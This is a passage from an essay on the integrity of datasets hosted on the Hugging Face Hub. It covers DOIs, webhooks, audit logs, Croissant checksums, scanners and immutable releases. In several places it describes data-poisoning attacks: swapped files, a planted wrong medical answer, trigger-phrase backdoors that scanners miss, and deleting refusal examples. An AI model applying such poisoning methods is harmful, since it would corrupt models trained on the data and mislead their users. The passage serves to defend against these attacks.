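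DOIs don't generally guarantee fixed contents. Hugging Face registers its DOIs through DataCite, whose *Versioning* allows a publisher to keep the same DOI after a minor change and recommends a new one after a major change, but the publisher decides which changes are major. The repository described in CERN's *DOI versioning* requires a new version, with its own DOI, whenever the files change. A separate "Concept DOI" always leads to the latest version. A Hugging Face publisher who wants readers to find the exact data should print the commit hash beside the DOI.

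A DOI's lock on a dataset is also less permanent than some publishers think. Imageomics Institute's *DOI Generation* warns researchers that there is "no removing data" after they generate a Hugging Face DOI. But in *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, fdelucaf describes an exception. Their organisation had combined several openly licensed datasets, and the owner of one might withdraw its licence. The organisation couldn't delete or hide the combined dataset until Hugging Face's staff removed the DOI after an email.

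### Finding out about a change

The Hub can already report edits through webhooks, which are automatic messages from one web service to another. Any user can set one up for any repository, including other people's. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, the message about a change lists each branch or tag that moved, with its old and new commit hashes, and also reports deletions. If an attacker moved a tag for a weekend and then moved it back, a webhook would report the move, but the commit history wouldn't show it.

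But the user has to set up the webhook before the change and run a server to receive the messages, which is too much work for most people who just want to fine-tune a model. Each webhook can also send only 1,000 messages a day unless the user arranges a higher limit.

Webhooks can also make a swap worse. One Hugging Face guide shows how to fine-tune a new model whenever a dataset changes. If an attacker replaced the data, this program would immediately start training on the new data. It would be safer to have the webhook compare the old and new rows, then train only after someone has approved the changes.

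Email would suit more users, but the Hub doesn't send it for new commits. Hugging Face's *Notifications* lists discussions, pull requests and comments, but not commits, and an older reply in *[FEEDBACK] Notifications* explains that watching a repository doesn't give notice of them. An attacker with stolen credentials can therefore commit directly to "main" without triggering an email to people watching the dataset, even though a pull request would trigger one.

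The `datasets` library could warn people when the data they are loading has changed. The cache already records the commit that "main" pointed to last time, so the library could print a message such as "2 data files have changed since you last loaded this dataset". To avoid constant warnings about typo fixes in the README, it could ignore edits that don't affect the data or the dataset configuration. This would cost Hugging Face little to run. It wouldn't help people loading the dataset for the first time or on a new machine.

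A hub could keep a public record of new commits and moved tags. Hugging Face has audit logs, but only administrators of organisations on paid plans can read them. The complete list of events in Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* includes the removal of a DOI and the deletion of a large file, but not a new commit or a moved tag. An organisation would therefore find no record there of a tag that was moved for a weekend and then moved back.

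A public log of references could be very simple:

| Time | Reference | Old commit | New commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:04 | `v1.0` | cac0ca | e19b44 |
| Sunday, 23:10 | `v1.0` | e19b44 | cac0ca |

Anyone who loaded version 1.0 on Saturday could look up the date and learn that they had received different data. If each entry contained a hash of the entry before it, as Git commits do, outsiders who kept the latest hash could detect whether anyone later deleted or rewrote an entry. The log would need little storage because it would contain no data files. A university or security company could run its own, since Hugging Face offers a subscription to all the Hub's events to people who ask by email, but that log couldn't recover moves made before it started.

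### Reaching people who already have the data

A withdrawal is harder to announce than an edit, because the people who most need to know may never visit the repository again. The Hub doesn't seem to notify past downloaders. Publishers can email the users of a gated dataset, as BigCode promised to do for The Stack, or open a discussion, which sends an email to anyone watching the repository.

In *Webhook to track dataset downloads*, DataBoutique asked for a message each time somebody downloaded a dataset. The reply was that this wouldn't scale, because some popular models had more than a million downloads a day. Notifying past downloaders that a dataset has been withdrawn would be easier, because withdrawals are much rarer. But the Hub would have to keep a list of who had downloaded what, which many users might dislike, and it couldn't notify people who download without logging in.

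A list of withdrawn commits would avoid both problems. Each time a program loaded a dataset, the library would check whether the commit was on the list and, if it was, show the publisher's reason for withdrawing it. The warning would reach users who had pinned the old commit, without anyone having to record their names. It would miss people who work offline or load their own copies of the files.

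### Do Croissant files contain real checksums?

Croissant is a standard format for describing a dataset so that different programs can find and read its files. MLCommons, an association of AI companies and researchers, maintains it. A Croissant description can give each file's address, format and hash (in a field called `sha256`). The Hub generates these descriptions automatically, and more than 800,000 of its datasets have one, according to ODI, a British organisation that promotes open data. If the Hub's descriptions included the hashes, any program that reads Croissant could check the files without a Hugging Face library.

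The one example of what the Hub puts in this field is a 2024 description of a dataset's Parquet export, in *upload the croissant metadata (we might want to rename this)*. Its `sha256` field holds the address of a GitHub discussion instead of a hash. Croissant's validator checks for either a SHA-256 hash or an MD5 hash (an older kind), so Hugging Face probably added the link to fill a required field. The entry for the Parquet files gives only a pattern for their names. Hugging Face may have changed this since 2024, so it's worth checking the field's contents before relying on it.

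An example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* has a `sha256` value of 32 characters, but a SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal has 64. The value may be an MD5 hash in the wrong field. A program that checked it strictly would reject the correct file. Nobody seems to have noticed, which suggests that few people run the check.

Some datasets have no description to check. In *Generating Croissant Metadata for Custom Image Dataset*, a publisher reports that the Hub didn't generate one for a dataset with a loading script.

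The Hub should be able to fill in real values easily, because it already stores the SHA-256 hash of every large file. But it would presumably update the hashes after each edit, so people could use them to detect a swap only if somebody had kept an earlier copy of the description. A conference could keep copies for the datasets in the papers it accepts, for example.

### What can a scanner find?

The Hub scans uploaded files and shows the results beside them. In Hugging Face's *doc-build*, another dataset of documentation, ZIP files are labelled "Safe" and "No problematic imports detected". The second label refers to code in pickle files. A scanner can list the functions a pickle file would call and compare them with a list of dangerous ones. Antivirus software looks for known malware. A scanner can also find working access tokens, as Truffle Security's did.

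There is no comparable test for a harmful training example. Suppose someone adds a row to an instruction dataset in which the question is whether two medicines are safe together and the answer is "yes", when the truth is "no". The row contains no code and has the right columns. To detect the problem, a scanner would need both the correct answer and the purpose of the row, because the same wrong answer would be appropriate in the "rejected" column of a preference dataset.

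An attack with a trigger phrase can be harder to find, because each row may look harmless by itself and the pattern appears only when somebody compares a few hundred rows. A language model could read every row and would probably catch crude attacks, but this would be expensive across 1.5 million datasets and would also flag many legitimate datasets about crime, medicine or security. An attacker could test their rows on similar models before uploading them.

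The "Safe" label could therefore mislead people who take it as a judgement of the data. "No malware found" would be more accurate. A hub could do more about swaps by showing which rows changed between two commits. It wouldn't need to decide whether a row was malicious, and owners could use the same comparison to review pull requests.

### Should releases be unalterable?

A hub could offer unalterable releases, which would permanently tie a name such as "v1.0" to one commit. Writing `revision="v1.0"` would then protect a user as well as giving the full commit hash. The library could also load the latest release by default instead of "main". The owner, or someone who hijacked the account, could still publish a malicious version 1.1, but it would appear openly as a new release with its own name and date.

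The case against preventing deletion is that publishers sometimes have to remove private, illegal or unlicensed data. In an example from Ayrey, somebody pasted code containing a working Amazon cloud key into a chatbot, the conversation became part of a public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and other people copied it about 18 times. The key's owner can make every copy useless by cancelling the key, but a person whose home address is in a dataset can't do that, so they depend on the hub being able to delete it.

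These aims conflict less than they seem to, because stopping a swap only requires a ban on replacement. A hub could let publishers remove a release but forbid them to reuse its name. Anyone who requested the removed version would get an error message with the date, the reason and the name of the account that removed it. A thief could still break other people's programs by removing a release, but couldn't quietly give those programs different data. The message would have to describe the removed material in general terms. It might also have to omit the file's hash, because anyone with all the other rows could use the hash to test guesses at a missing phone number.

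A waiting period before a release becomes permanent would help with mistakes that people notice early. Redivis, a platform for research data, describes one in *dois and provenance*. A new DOI there stays a draft for seven days, during which the publisher can withdraw the version, and then becomes permanent. Users would have to treat a release as provisional during that week. Many problems take much longer than a week to find, so a hub would still need a way to remove older releases.

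Removing a whole release because of 30 bad rows is very disruptive, so a hub could let publishers delete only those rows. The publisher of `org/reviews` would submit version 1.0.1, and the hub would automatically confirm that the new version deleted 30 of the 50,000 rows and left the other 49,970 unchanged. Users could choose to accept deletions automatically, so that they stop using withdrawn data, and still review any other change before accepting it.

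An attacker with write access could still do some damage just by deleting data, such as every example in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request. The hub could limit this by accepting only small deletions automatically and asking users to approve the rest.
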